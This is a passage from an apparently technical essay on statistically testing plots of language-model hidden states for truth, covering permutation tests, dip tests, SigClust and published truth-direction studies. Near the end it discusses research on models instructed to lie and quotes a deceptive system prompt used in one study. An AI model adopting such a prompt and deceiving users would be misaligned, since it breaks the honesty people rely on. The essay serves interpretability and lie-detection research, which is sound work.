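Pairs also allow a stricter measure. Sharma and colleagues report a within-question AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers only if they belong to the same question. With one true and one false statement per city, this is the share of cities whose true statement scores higher. Differences between cities cancel out, so a score that only identified the city would get an AUROC of 50 percent.

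### Shuffling the labels and repeating every choice

A permutation test measures how much separation the researcher's whole procedure finds when the labels mean nothing. The researcher first records the best AUROC on the real labels, $A_{\text{obs}}$. The next step is to shuffle the labels, repeat everything that used them, including the choice of layer and settings, and record the best AUROC again. After $B$ shuffles with results $A_1,\dots,A_B$, the p-value is

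$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:A_b\geq A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 999 shuffles does as well as the real labels, $p$ is 0.001.

The choices have to be part of the test because searching produces separation by itself. Suppose a researcher makes a PCA map for each of the 320 combinations of ten tokens and 32 layers, and keeps the one where PC1 best separates the colours. The orientation of a component is arbitrary, so an AUROC of 0.4 counts as 0.6. If the labels are random and the tries are independent, the best AUROC will typically be:

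| Number of tries | 100 statements | 400 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 320 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 3,200 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

A reader might mistake an AUROC of 0.68 for a modest discovery. The tries are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the inflation is smaller than in the table. The permutation test accounts for this dependence automatically.

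Mishra and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these probes had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers. The AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 for probes trained on the unshuffled labels came from the best layer, so a fairer comparison would use the best layer for the shuffled labels too.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used 45 pairs of statements about common facts, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single axis reached a cross-validated AUROC of 0.938 at its best layer. Vicidomini then ran 200 shuffles, each time swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs and searching for the best layer again. The best AUROC averaged 0.588 across the shuffles and was below 0.664 in 95 percent of them. None reached 0.938, so $p$ was 1/201, or about 0.005.

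The test takes little compute for PCA, t-SNE and UMAP maps made without labels, because the researcher makes all the candidate maps once and only rescores them after each shuffle. An axis fitted to the labels, or a supervised UMAP map, must be refitted after every shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes between shuffling the labels for one fixed classifier and training a new classifier on each shuffle. The difference matters when the axis was fitted to the same dots that appear on the plot. In the earlier example with pure noise, the fitted axis separated the labels by 6.4 standard deviations. Shuffling the labels without refitting the axis would give gaps of only about 0.1, so the noise would appear highly significant.

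*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) defines the permutation test as a test of the hypothesis that the data and the labels are independent. Passing it is evidence that the hidden states and the labels are dependent, but any confound also makes them dependent.

Passing a permutation test also doesn't show that the chosen axis is special. Yen tested a probe on 170 claims in which Qwen2.5-7B either restored a true year or copied a false one from a passage. At the last layer the probe's AUROC was 0.98, and a permutation test covering 21 layers gave the smallest possible p-value. But 95 percent of random directions at that layer had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91, which means many random directions also separated the two kinds of claim quite well. After Yen corrected for the number of layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only with two of the three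 methods of drawing them.

### Groups that match the labels by luck

t-SNE and UMAP can invent groups, but if the map was made without labels, invented groups will rarely match them. Suppose a map divides 100 statements into two meaningless groups of 50, and someone labels 50 of the statements true at random. For 80 percent agreement, 40 of the 50 true statements must fall in the same group. The chance that at least 40 fall in a given group is

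$$\sum_{k=40}^{50}\binom{50}{k}^2\Big/\binom{100}{50}\approx 1.1\times10^{-9},$$

or about one in a billion (two in a billion if either group can be the "true" one). Even if the researcher searched through 1,000 maps, the chance would be only about two in a million. Weak agreement is another matter. Random labels reach at least 60 percent in about one map in 14.

The calculation assumes that the statements are independent. If the 100 statements are ten answers to each of ten questions, and all the answers to a question have the same label and fall in the same group, there are effectively only ten statements. Agreement of 80 percent or more then happens by chance about one time in five.

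If the statements are independent, a strong match between the colours and the groups on a map made without labels is therefore almost certainly not a coincidence. The groups differ in truth or in something correlated with truth, and other experiments are needed to determine which.

### One cloud or two groups

Held-out separation and permutation tests show that the labels are predictable from the hidden states. Neither shows that the data form two groups. Suppose the held-out scores of the true and false statements follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means at $d/2$ and $-d/2$, where $d$ is Cohen's d. If $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve, the density of all the scores together is

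$$f(x)=\tfrac12\varphi(x-\tfrac d2)+\tfrac12\varphi(x+\tfrac d2).$$

Its curvature at the midpoint is

$$f''(0)=\left(\tfrac{d^2}{4}-1\right)\varphi(\tfrac d2).$$

The curvature at the midpoint is negative when $d$ is less than 2, and the midpoint is the top of a single hump. When $d$ exceeds 2, the curvature is positive and the midpoint lies in a valley between two peaks. The AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

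| Cohen's d | AUROC | Shape of all scores together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.84 | One peak |
| 2 | 0.92 | One peak with a flat top |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | Two peaks, valley at 87% of their height |
| 3 | 0.98 | Two peaks, valley at 64% |
| 4 | 0.998 | Two peaks, valley at 27% |

Lee, Seo and Lim measured effect sizes of roughly 1.2 to 1.7 along their mean-difference axis, all within the one-peak range. Vicidomini found the same pattern in 250 pairs of less familiar facts. The AUROC along one axis was 0.795, but the true and false statements formed no distinct clumps in two or three dimensions.

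Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985, checks for more than one peak. It works on a single list of numbers, here the uncoloured scores of the statements in half B. Let $F(x)$ be the share of scores no greater than $x$. If the distribution has one peak, $F$ rises ever more steeply up to the peak and ever less steeply after it. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) gives the formula

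$$\mathrm{Dip}(F)=\inf_{G\in\mathcal U}\sup_x|F(x)-G(x)|,$$

where $\mathcal U$ contains all one-peaked distributions. The dip is the largest vertical gap between $F$ and the one-peaked curve that fits it best. To get a p-value, the researcher draws many samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which is the hardest one-peaked case to tell from two peaks, and counts how many have a larger dip.

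The axis must come from data other than the data being tested. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes a "dip hunting" test that uses a clustering algorithm to find a direction in one part of the data, then applies the dip test to the other part along that direction. Common clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data have none, and *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) warns that the clustering itself can create several peaks. For the same reason, a dip test on t-SNE or UMAP coordinates would mostly measure the gaps that the method adds.

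A low p-value is evidence of more than one peak, but the peaks may be two templates or two topics. Colouring the histogram by label afterwards shows whether the peaks match the truth labels. A high p-value is weak evidence of a single cloud. Two equal bell curves three standard deviations apart have a dip of only about 0.016 (the maximum is 0.25). A sample of 400 scores from a flat distribution often has a dip that large by chance, so the test would frequently miss these two groups.

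*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies the dip test to the distances between all pairs of points, so it doesn't need an axis. The 400 statements have 79,800 such distances. If there are clear groups, the distances within groups form one peak and the distances between groups form another. This approach fails when there is noise in thousands of dimensions, because a difference in truth value then barely changes the distances and the two peaks merge.

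### SigClust

Liu and colleagues introduced SigClust in 2008 for data with many dimensions and few data points. It tests whether a split into two clusters is stronger than one would expect from a single multivariate bell curve. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) summarises the procedure. An algorithm called 2-means first divides the hidden states into two clusters, $C_1$ and $C_2$, so that they lie as close as possible to their cluster's mean. The cluster index is the share of the total variation that remains within the clusters:

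$$\mathrm{CI}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{j\in C_k}\|x_j-\bar{x}^{(k)}\|^2}{\sum_{j}\|x_j-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

The researcher then fits one bell curve to all the data, simulates many datasets from it and runs 2-means on each. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a lower index than the real dataset. The simulation is needed because 2-means lowers the index on any data. For example, cutting a one-dimensional bell curve in half reduces the index to 0.36, even though the data has no groups.

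The simulation needs only the variances along the principal components, but 400 statements are too few to estimate 4,096 variances well. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) offers a better way to estimate them when there are more dimensions than data points.

A low p-value from SigClust shows that the data do not come from a single bell curve, but one lopsided cloud could also produce it. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (Helgeson and Bair, 2016) therefore compares the data with a one-peaked distribution that need not be a bell curve. SigClust also ignores the labels, so its two clusters may reflect different topics, and the researcher still has to count how many true and false statements each contains.

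SigClust can also miss real groups. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows that the standard version cannot confirm a cluster of outliers, which matters when only a few of a model's answers are false. High-dimensional noise can also hide groups. In the example with a gap of 4 standard deviations and 4,096 noisy dimensions, splitting the statements by truth would lower the index by only about 0.35 percent. The best split of pure noise would lower it by at least as much, so SigClust would probably not detect the two groups, even though one direction separates them almost perfectly.

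### How faithfully the map shows the full space

Separation tests in the full space do not reveal how well the map represents it. For PCA, the usual measure is the variance explained. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances along the components, the map shows the share

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

De Bodt and colleagues recommend printing each principal component's share of the variance on its axis. If the plotted components have a high share, the plot shows most of the variation, but true and false statements may still differ along a later component.

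Variance explained has no counterpart for t-SNE and UMAP, so researchers compare neighbours instead. Let $U_k(i)$ be the statements that are among the $k$ nearest to statement $i$ on the map but not in the full space. Let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of statement $j$ when all the others are ordered by their distance from $i$ in the full space. The trustworthiness of a map of $n$ statements, as *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) defines it, is

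$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\bigl(r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

Continuity measures the opposite error. It uses $V_k(i)$, the statements that are among the $k$ nearest in the full space but not on the map, and their ranks $\hat r(i,j)$ on the map:

$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in V_k(i)}\bigl(\hat r(i,j)-k\bigr).$$

Low trustworthiness means that statements are close together on the map but far apart in the full space, as when a clump contains unrelated statements. Low continuity means that neighbours in the full space are far apart on the map, as when the map splits one group in two.

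Both measures run from 0 to 1, but their scores are easy to misread. For 400 statements and $k=10$, a map with the dots in random positions has a trustworthiness of about 0.51. A map that replaced all ten nearest neighbours of every statement with the next ten would preserve none of the original neighbours, yet its trustworthiness would be 0.986, because the new neighbours are only slightly further away in the full data. De Bodt and colleagues caution that such scores are useful for comparing maps but hard to interpret on their own, since the best possible score for a dataset is usually unknown.

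Neither measure can detect an exaggerated gap, because both use only the order of the distances. Bergam and colleagues built impostor datasets with the same order of distances as the originals, so a map gets the same scores whether it is compared with the original or the impostor.

Measures that use the labels come closer to what a reader of a true/false plot wants to know. One is the share of each statement's $k$ nearest neighbours that have its own label:

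$$L(k)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\#\{j\in N_k(i):\text{label}_j=\text{label}_i\},$$

where $N_k(i)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours. The researcher computes it once in the full space and once on the map. Chance is about 50 percent for balanced labels but 82 percent if one statement in ten is false. In the running example, the other statement about the same city should not count as a neighbour. It is likely to be close and always has the opposite label, which would make the agreement look too low.

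If 80 percent of neighboring statements share a label in the full space and 85 percent do on the map, the map fairly represents which statements lie near one another. A rise from 60 to 95 percent can occur without error, because t-SNE and UMAP can combine many weak ties into clear groups, but the map then makes a weak tendency look like a sharp division. A rise from 50 to 95 percent would be very surprising for a map made without labels, and the researcher should check whether the software received the labels.

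The silhouette score also needs to be computed in both the plot and the full space. Unlike trustworthiness, the full-space silhouette score falls when the clusters are weaker, so it would reveal a plot that shows stronger clusters than the full data has. But a full-space score near 0 can also come from noise in dimensions that don't separate truth from lies. Reporting a held-out AUROC with the two silhouette scores lets readers distinguish a weak difference from a strong one obscured by noise.

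## Published plots of simple true and false statements

The tests in the previous section need the hidden states, but readers of a paper usually have only the figures and the authors' account of how they made them. The PCA plots in *The Geometry of Truth* are good practice for reading such figures because Marks and Tegmark explain their choices in detail and include plots that complicate a simple reading, and because several later papers reuse their datasets. The models are now several generations old, with LLaMA-13B in the 2023 version and three sizes of LLaMA-2 in the 2024 version. In the main plots, most datasets split into a cloud of true statements and a cloud of false ones.

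### The choices behind the plots

Marks and Tegmark built most of their datasets from one template each and removed material that the model might mishandle or that might make the plots less clear. For the city statements, they kept only cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries, and dropped city-states and cities that share a name. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" by hand and deleted words with several good translations.

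"The Geometry of Truth" uses only numbers between 51 and 99 in its comparisons, such as "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one", a limit set "for the sake of visualization". LLaMA-13B's hidden states reflect the size of a number, and they differ much more between one and ten than between fifty and sixty. When the dataset included small numbers, number size dominated the first principal components. The same model and method can therefore produce a plot of truth or of number size, depending on which numbers the researcher includes.

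The layer and token were chosen using patching, the swapping experiment described earlier. Patching identifies hidden states that affect the model's answer, whether or not the colours separate well there, so it is a fairer way to choose than looking for the cleanest plot. In the two smaller LLaMA-2 models, patching showed that information about the whole statement collects at the full stop. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, this happened for the city statements but not for the Spanish ones, so the best token can depend on both the model and the dataset.

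The full stop also has the advantage that, unlike the last word, it is the same in every statement. Vicidomini measured the difference this makes in six models. With a full stop at the end, the AUROC at layer 0, before the model has done any processing, was exactly 0.5. Without it, the average was 0.534, because the last word carried some information about the label. With the full stop, a probe on all dimensions beat a single axis by 0.094 on average, but without it the advantage shrank to 0.016, which made truth look simpler than it was. Vicidomini concludes that without the full stop, the single axis was largely picking up the identity of the last word.

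The token can also determine which component separates true from false claims. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran PCA on the differences between Llama-2-7B's hidden states for paired inputs that assert and deny the same claim. For the city data, PC1 classified the claims with 99 percent accuracy at the answer token but only 51 percent at the full stop, where PC2 reached 97 percent. For number comparisons at the full stop, the first three components performed close to chance and PC4 reached 94 percent, so a plot of PC1 and PC2 would not have shown the separation.

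### Centring each dataset separately

When Marks and Tegmark plot several datasets together, they subtract each dataset's own mean before running PCA. They explain in the notes to their online charts that the datasets would otherwise be displaced from one another.

Suppose two equally large datasets are each half true and half false, and the averages of the true and false statements are 4 apart in each. The averages of the two datasets are 10 apart because every sentence in one of them contains the word "not". The distance between the datasets adds $10^2/4 = 25$ to the variance along its direction, while the truth gap adds only $4^2/4 = 4$ along its own. PC1 of the combined data would therefore probably separate sentences with "not" from sentences without it. Centring each dataset separately removes the 25 and leaves the 4, so the truth gap is much more likely to be visible in the plot.

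But the centred plot doesn't show whether a single line would separate true from false statements in both datasets before centring. A detector given one new statement has no dataset mean to subtract, so it needs such a line or another way to correct for the type of sentence.

Separate centring also works best if every dataset has the same share of true statements. Suppose the average true and false statements are 4 apart. After centring, they are at 2 and −2 if half the statements are true, but at 0.4 and −3.6 if 90 percent are true. With a standard deviation of 1 within each group, about a third of the true statements in the second dataset would then fall below zero, on the same side as the first dataset's false statements. Marks and Tegmark avoided this by balancing their datasets. For example, in the sentences that join two city statements with "and", each statement is true with probability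 $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, so both are true half the time.

### Plots that group statements by something else

Not all of Marks and Tegmark's plots separate statements by truth. In one plot of number comparisons, statements clustered by whether they contained the token "eighty", much as statements ending in "China" grouped together in the last-word plots mentioned earlier. Such groups are easy to recognise as irrelevant because they contain both colours. If the countries had not been balanced between true and false statements, the "China" group could have been mostly blue and been mistaken for a cluster of truths.

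Even the simple datasets have prominent directions unrelated to truth. In the online chart of "larger than" statements, one axis separates true from false, and another seems to follow the absolute difference between the two numbers. The "smaller than" statements separate poorly in two dimensions and better in three, and Marks and Tegmark don't know why.

In more varied datasets, true and false statements mostly don't separate when plotted on the dataset's own principal components. The company claims, for example, spread out by sentence template. A collection of miscellaneous claims, such as "Rabbits can partially digest memories", partly separated in LLaMA-13B, to the authors' surprise. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* found no separation of these miscellaneous claims at any layer of Llama-3.1-8B, although the city statements were almost linearly separable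 by layer 14.

Marks and Tegmark could still separate the varied datasets by projecting them onto the principal components of the city statements. Neither the labels nor the wording of the varied data influenced these axes, so this is better evidence than a split on axes chosen to suit the dataset. It also confirms that the datasets' own PCA plots had failed to show an existing difference. But it doesn't establish what that difference is. If the city axes reflected how plausible a statement sounds, they could separate other datasets by plausibility too.

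The 2023 version of the paper also reports that almost no linearly usable information about truth remained in the simple datasets after the top few components were removed. By contrast, Lee, Seo and Lim found that much of the signal in TruthfulQA lay beyond the first five components. Results about how much of the truth signal a PCA plot captures therefore apply to the dataset tested and may not hold for the model in general.

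### Why negated statements separate in another direction

Adding "not" to a city statement reverses its truth value. In LLaMA-13B, true and false plain statements separated along one direction, and true and false negated statements separated at right angles to it. If the hidden states differed only in truth, both sets would separate along the same line, with the true statements on the same side. The "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, with the true statements in one dataset on the same side as the false statements in the other.

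Marks and Tegmark suggest that the hidden states reflect two features. One agrees with truth in both datasets, and the other agrees with truth in one and reverses in the other. For city statements, the reversing feature could be whether the city and the country belong together:

| Statement | True? | Do city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing is in France | No | No |
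| Beijing is not in China | No | Yes |
| Beijing is not in France | Yes | No |

The columns agree for plain statements, which is the word-association confound described earlier, and are opposites for negated ones.

Let $g$ be the direction in which a hidden state moves when a statement is true, and $r$ the direction in which it moves when the city and country match. A "no" moves it the same distance the other way. The difference between the average true and false statements is then $2(g+r)$ for plain statements and $2(g-r)$ for negated ones. If $g$ and $r$ are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between these two differences is

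$$\frac{|g|^2-|r|^2}{|g|^2+|r|^2}.$$

If the two features are equally strong, the cosine is 0 and the datasets separate at right angles, as in the plot of LLaMA-13B. In Marks and Tegmark's illustration, $g$ is (1, 1) and $r$ is (−1, 1), so $g+r$ is (0, 2) and $g-r$ is (2, 0). The datasets separate in nearly opposite directions if the reversing feature is much stronger, and in nearly the same direction if the truth feature is.

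This explains all the patterns, but Marks and Tegmark also considered other explanations. One possibility is that the model has no truth feature, only features such as number size and the association between cities and countries, each of which happens to match the labels in some datasets. They reject this mainly because probes trained on one kind of statement often work on other kinds, and because moving hidden states along the probe's direction changes the model's answers.

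A separate truth feature for each type of statement is harder to rule out. Two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so one feature for plain truths and another for negated truths would also produce the right angle. The best evidence against separate features comes from other layers. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions. In later layers, the two directions became perpendicular and then aligned. A reversing feature that gives way to a truth feature would produce this sequence, but two unrelated features would not explain it.

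The choice of layer therefore determines which of these pictures a reader sees. Marks and Tegmark made most of their LLaMA-2-13B plots at layer 15 but used layer 12 to compare the city statements with their negations.

### Truth and probable text

A language model learns to predict text, so the probability of a statement is an obvious confound. Marks and Tegmark used LLaMA-2-70B to estimate how probable each statement was as a piece of text, and computed the correlation with truth:

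| Dataset | Correlation between truth and text probability |
|---|---|
| City statements | 0.85 |
| City statements with "not" | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Spanish translations with "not" | −0.89 |

These correlations are strong enough that a direction tracking only probability could separate the city statements into two clear groups. If the log probabilities of true and false statements followed bell curves of equal width, and the two groups were equally large, a correlation of 0.85 would correspond to a Cohen's d of about 3.2 and an AUROC of about 0.99.

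Ranking by probability would put the negated statements in the wrong order. Their correlation of −0.63 gives an AUROC of about 0.13 by the same calculation. "Beijing is not in China" is false but contains two words that often occur together, while "Beijing is not in France" is true but an odd thing to write. If the hidden states reflected only probability, the two datasets would separate in opposite directions, as they did in the early layers. Probability alone therefore doesn't explain the right angle or the later alignment.

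Probability also can't explain every reversal. In the number comparisons, it was almost uncorrelated with truth, yet true and false statements still separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A feature representing whether the first number is larger would produce that pattern.

To test the role of probability more directly, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely", with 10,000 passages written by LLaMA-13B that make no factual claims. Each passage ends with either the token the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. Probes trained to tell these endings apart classified truth well in the Spanish translations, where true statements tend to be more probable than false ones, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be less probable. The hidden states must therefore contain information about truth beyond the likelihood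 that these probes detect.

However, the dataset tests only whether the final token was expected, not whether the whole statement is plausible or whether a city and a country are associated. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

### A plane instead of a single direction

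Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the two-feature explanation into a model that they could fit. They used six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, each with plain and negated statements. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B, they recorded the hidden state at the full stop in layer 12 and approximated it as

$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

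Here $\mu$ is the dataset's mean, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. The product $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the statement without "not" would be true, so $t_P$ corresponds to the last column of the table about Beijing.

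In their main figure, Bürger and colleagues plot the statements in the plane of $t_G$ and $t_P$. The labels determined both axes, so the figure alone would prove little. But they also left out each topic in turn, fitted the directions on the other five and tested them on the one left out. Along $t_G$, accuracy was high for both plain and negated statements. Along $t_P$, it was high for plain statements and near zero for negated ones, so the direction ranked the negated statements almost perfectly in reverse.

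They then used PCA to count how many directions are needed to represent truth. They centred each dataset separately, then averaged its true statements into one point and its false statements into another. For the six plain datasets, PC1 explained about 60 percent of the variance among these averages. When they added the negated datasets, the first two components together explained more than 60 percent. The cosine similarity was 0.87 between PC1 and $t_G$, and 0.93 between PC2 and $t_P$.

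In a centred dataset with equally many true and false statements, the average of the true statements is the exact opposite of the average of the false ones, so each dataset contributes one line through the origin. If the six lines were equally long and unrelated, they would be almost perpendicular, and each component would account for about a sixth of the variance, or 17 percent. The observed 60 percent is well above that, so the topics share a direction. But the 60 percent is a share of the variance among averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual statements, so the same direction may account for a much smaller share of the variance in the statements themselves.

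The count of two directions also depends on the centring. Schouten and Bloem repeated the experiment with city statements in Llama-2 and found three perpendicular directions. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether the version without "not" was true, and the third separated statements with "not" from those without. Centring plain and negated statements separately removes the third direction because it subtracts the average difference between the two groups.

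Bürger and colleagues found that plain and negated statements need slightly different thresholds, and that the separation along $t_G$ shrinks as sentences get longer. Their classifier therefore corrects for both. It averaged 94 percent accuracy on new topics, about the same as ordinary logistic regression. On sentences joined with "and" or "or", it averaged only 75 percent, compared with 70 percent for logistic regression. On 104 clear-cut replies in role-played scenarios, 49 of them lies, it scored 95 percent and logistic regression scored 79 percent.

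Some of the information that distinguishes true from false statements lies outside the plane. The city statements used for training remained linearly separable even after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions. They attribute this to features that match truth only within one topic, which is why they gave every topic equal weight when fitting $t_G$.

One could also describe the same plane with one truth direction for plain statements and another for negated ones, as the rival explanation of the right angle does. Bürger and colleagues prefer $t_G$ and $t_P$ because true and false number comparisons, which the model seems to represent as neither plain nor negated, separate along $t_G$ alone.

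### How the picture changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the variation within each group. Truth and the reversing feature both increase the distance between true and false statements within a dataset, so this measure cannot distinguish between them and can favour a layer where the reversing feature is still strong.

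In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on held-out plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

A plot of plain statements from layer 7 could thus pass every test in the previous section. True and false statements about held-out cities would separate, and no shuffled set of labels would separate as well. Yet the axis would place the false statement "Beijing is not in China" nearer the true end than the true statement "Beijing is not in France". This error can be detected only with statements in which truth and the reversing feature disagree.

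Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance, in Bürger and colleagues' sense, lies along each direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, the shares are proportional to $|g|^2$ and $|r|^2$, so the cosine formula gives the angle at which plain and negated statements separate:

| Layer | Share along $t_G$ | Share along $t_P$ | Implied angle |
|---|---|---|---|
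| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | 126° |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 90° |
| 16 | larger than $t_P$ | falling | below 90° |

The angle also explains the AUROCs. A probe that points along $g+r$ scores true negated statements above false ones only if $|g|$ exceeds $|r|$. At layer 7 the reversing feature is stronger, so the probe ranks them backwards, but a few layers later $|g|$ is larger. Together the two directions account for about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two-thirds at layer 12, so a good deal of it lies outside both.

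Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture captures a passing stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. The evidence for this is good. Marks and Tegmark had already seen the same rotation in LLaMA-2-13B, and the two directions are about equally strong at the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied. Bürger and colleagues found the plane in several models, but many models could pass through the same stage.

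The depth of this stage varies. Vicidomini found that an axis fitted to plain statements halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.981 on plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the plain and negated truth directions was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. The strongest direction in the differences between paired true and false statements of both kinds had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$, which reverses under negation, and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. The general direction still classified negated statements at that layer with an AUROC of 0.954.

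*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a consistent direction for the word "not" in PCA plots of the early layers, with almost perfect accuracy by layer 4, but the parts of the network around layer 14 had an important causal role in processing the word. This fits the idea that the hidden states record the presence of "not" well before they reflect its effect on the truth of the sentence.

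Layers can also differ in ways unrelated to meaning. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* includes PCA plots of puzzles and statements at four depths. At layer 12, PC1 held 92.2 percent of the variance, but its correlation with the length of the hidden-state vectors was 0.99995. When all vectors were scaled to the same length, PC1's share fell to 26.1 percent. A reader who saw only the 92.2 percent figure might have thought the plot represented the data exceptionally well.

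*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) cites Poulis and colleagues as the reason for fitting a new truth direction at each layer, using 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements. It accepts a layer only if that layer's direction reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on statements left out of the fit. The first layer to pass was layer 14 of 32 in one Llama model and layer 21 of 80 in another.

### Harder statements and different prompts

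City statements are about the easiest case. Poulis and colleagues also used arithmetic and counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". For each task, they plotted the hidden states at layer 25, with the probe's direction on the horizontal axis and the direction of greatest remaining variance on the vertical axis. True and false statements formed clearly separate clusters in the simple city task but were almost indistinguishable in the counting task.

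The true and false statements look less separable in the counting plot than the probe's AUROC of 0.82 might suggest. If the scores follow bell curves, that AUROC corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.3, and two groups that close together overlap heavily when plotted. The vertical axis also makes the difference harder to see, because it held 42.6 percent of the variance, compared with 1.1 percent for the probe's direction. Even for the plain city statements, the vertical axis held 29.3 percent and the probe's direction 17.0 percent.

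The words around a statement can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple city statements became almost perpendicular to those found without the prompt. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. A nonsense sentence of the same length, "Green table running bright", also changed the directions, though less than the question did. An axis taken from one paper's plot may therefore fail to separate the same statements under another paper's prompt.

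## Published plots of instructed lies and wrong answers

A true and a false city statement differ by one country name, and Marks and Tegmark balanced those names between the two labels. The data in plots of instructed lies and wrong answers is seldom balanced this way. The prompt for a lie contains an instruction to lie, and a wrong answer may be longer than the right one or come from a different writer. Someone could then guess many of the labels from the text alone, so the hidden states could form two groups without representing truth.

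### The same statements under three instructions

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under three prompts, each of which asks for a verdict of "True" or "False" on a statement. The truthful prompt calls the model honest and asks for a correct verdict, and the neutral prompt doesn't mention honesty. The deceptive prompt begins "You are a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive" and asks for an incorrect verdict. The researchers saved the hidden state of the last token before the reply.

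Llama mostly followed both prompts. On plain statements about six topics, 97 percent of its answers were correct under the truthful prompt and 10 percent under the deceptive one. When the statements contained "not", the figures were 93 and 32 percent.

In the PCA plots for Llama, true and false statements about cities begin to separate around layer 8 and stay separate through layer 32 under all three prompts. In two more varied datasets, CommonClaim and CounterFact, true and false statements overlap at every layer. The researchers attribute this overlap to longer, more varied sentences, for which the first two components mostly reflect vocabulary and grammar.

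We would expect the split at layer 32 even if the model had no representation of truth. The last layer's hidden state determines the next word, and for city statements that word is almost always "True" for points of one colour and "False" for points of the other. Any yes-or-no task that the model performs well, such as saying whether a word has five letters, should produce a similar plot at the same token and layer.

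### What the probes predict

The researchers also trained probes to predict the verdict the prompt called for. For each layer and prompt, they used 5,000 examples for training and another 5,000 for testing. The probes did well under all three prompts, with the best accuracy near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The researchers concluded from this that the model's factual signal is still present when the model is told to lie, and that later layers reverse the answer.

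The probes can't establish this, because each prompt had its own probe. Under the deceptive prompt, the requested verdict is "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one, so predicting the verdict is the same task as predicting truth with the labels swapped. High accuracy shows that the hidden states differ between true and false statements, but not whether the difference reflects the truth or the answer the model is about to give.

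Training a probe under the truthful prompt and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one would distinguish these possibilities. The probe should still classify the statements correctly if it detects truth, but it should get most of them wrong if it detects the answer the model is about to give.

The paper's last plots use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. At each layer, the researchers plotted the two features whose averages differed most between the truthful and deceptive prompts. For Llama, they chose the two from about 128,000 features. On CommonClaim, where PCA had shown no groups, the dots formed distinct clusters at layers 16 and 32.

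The colours mark true and false statements in the PCA plots, but truthful and deceptive prompts in the feature plots, where each colour includes both true and false statements. The clusters in the feature plots therefore show that the prompts differ. The researchers present them as structure that PCA had missed, but they don't show whether PCA missed a split by truth. The researchers also used the labels to choose the axes, so the plots needed held-out statements.

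### Lying or being told to lie

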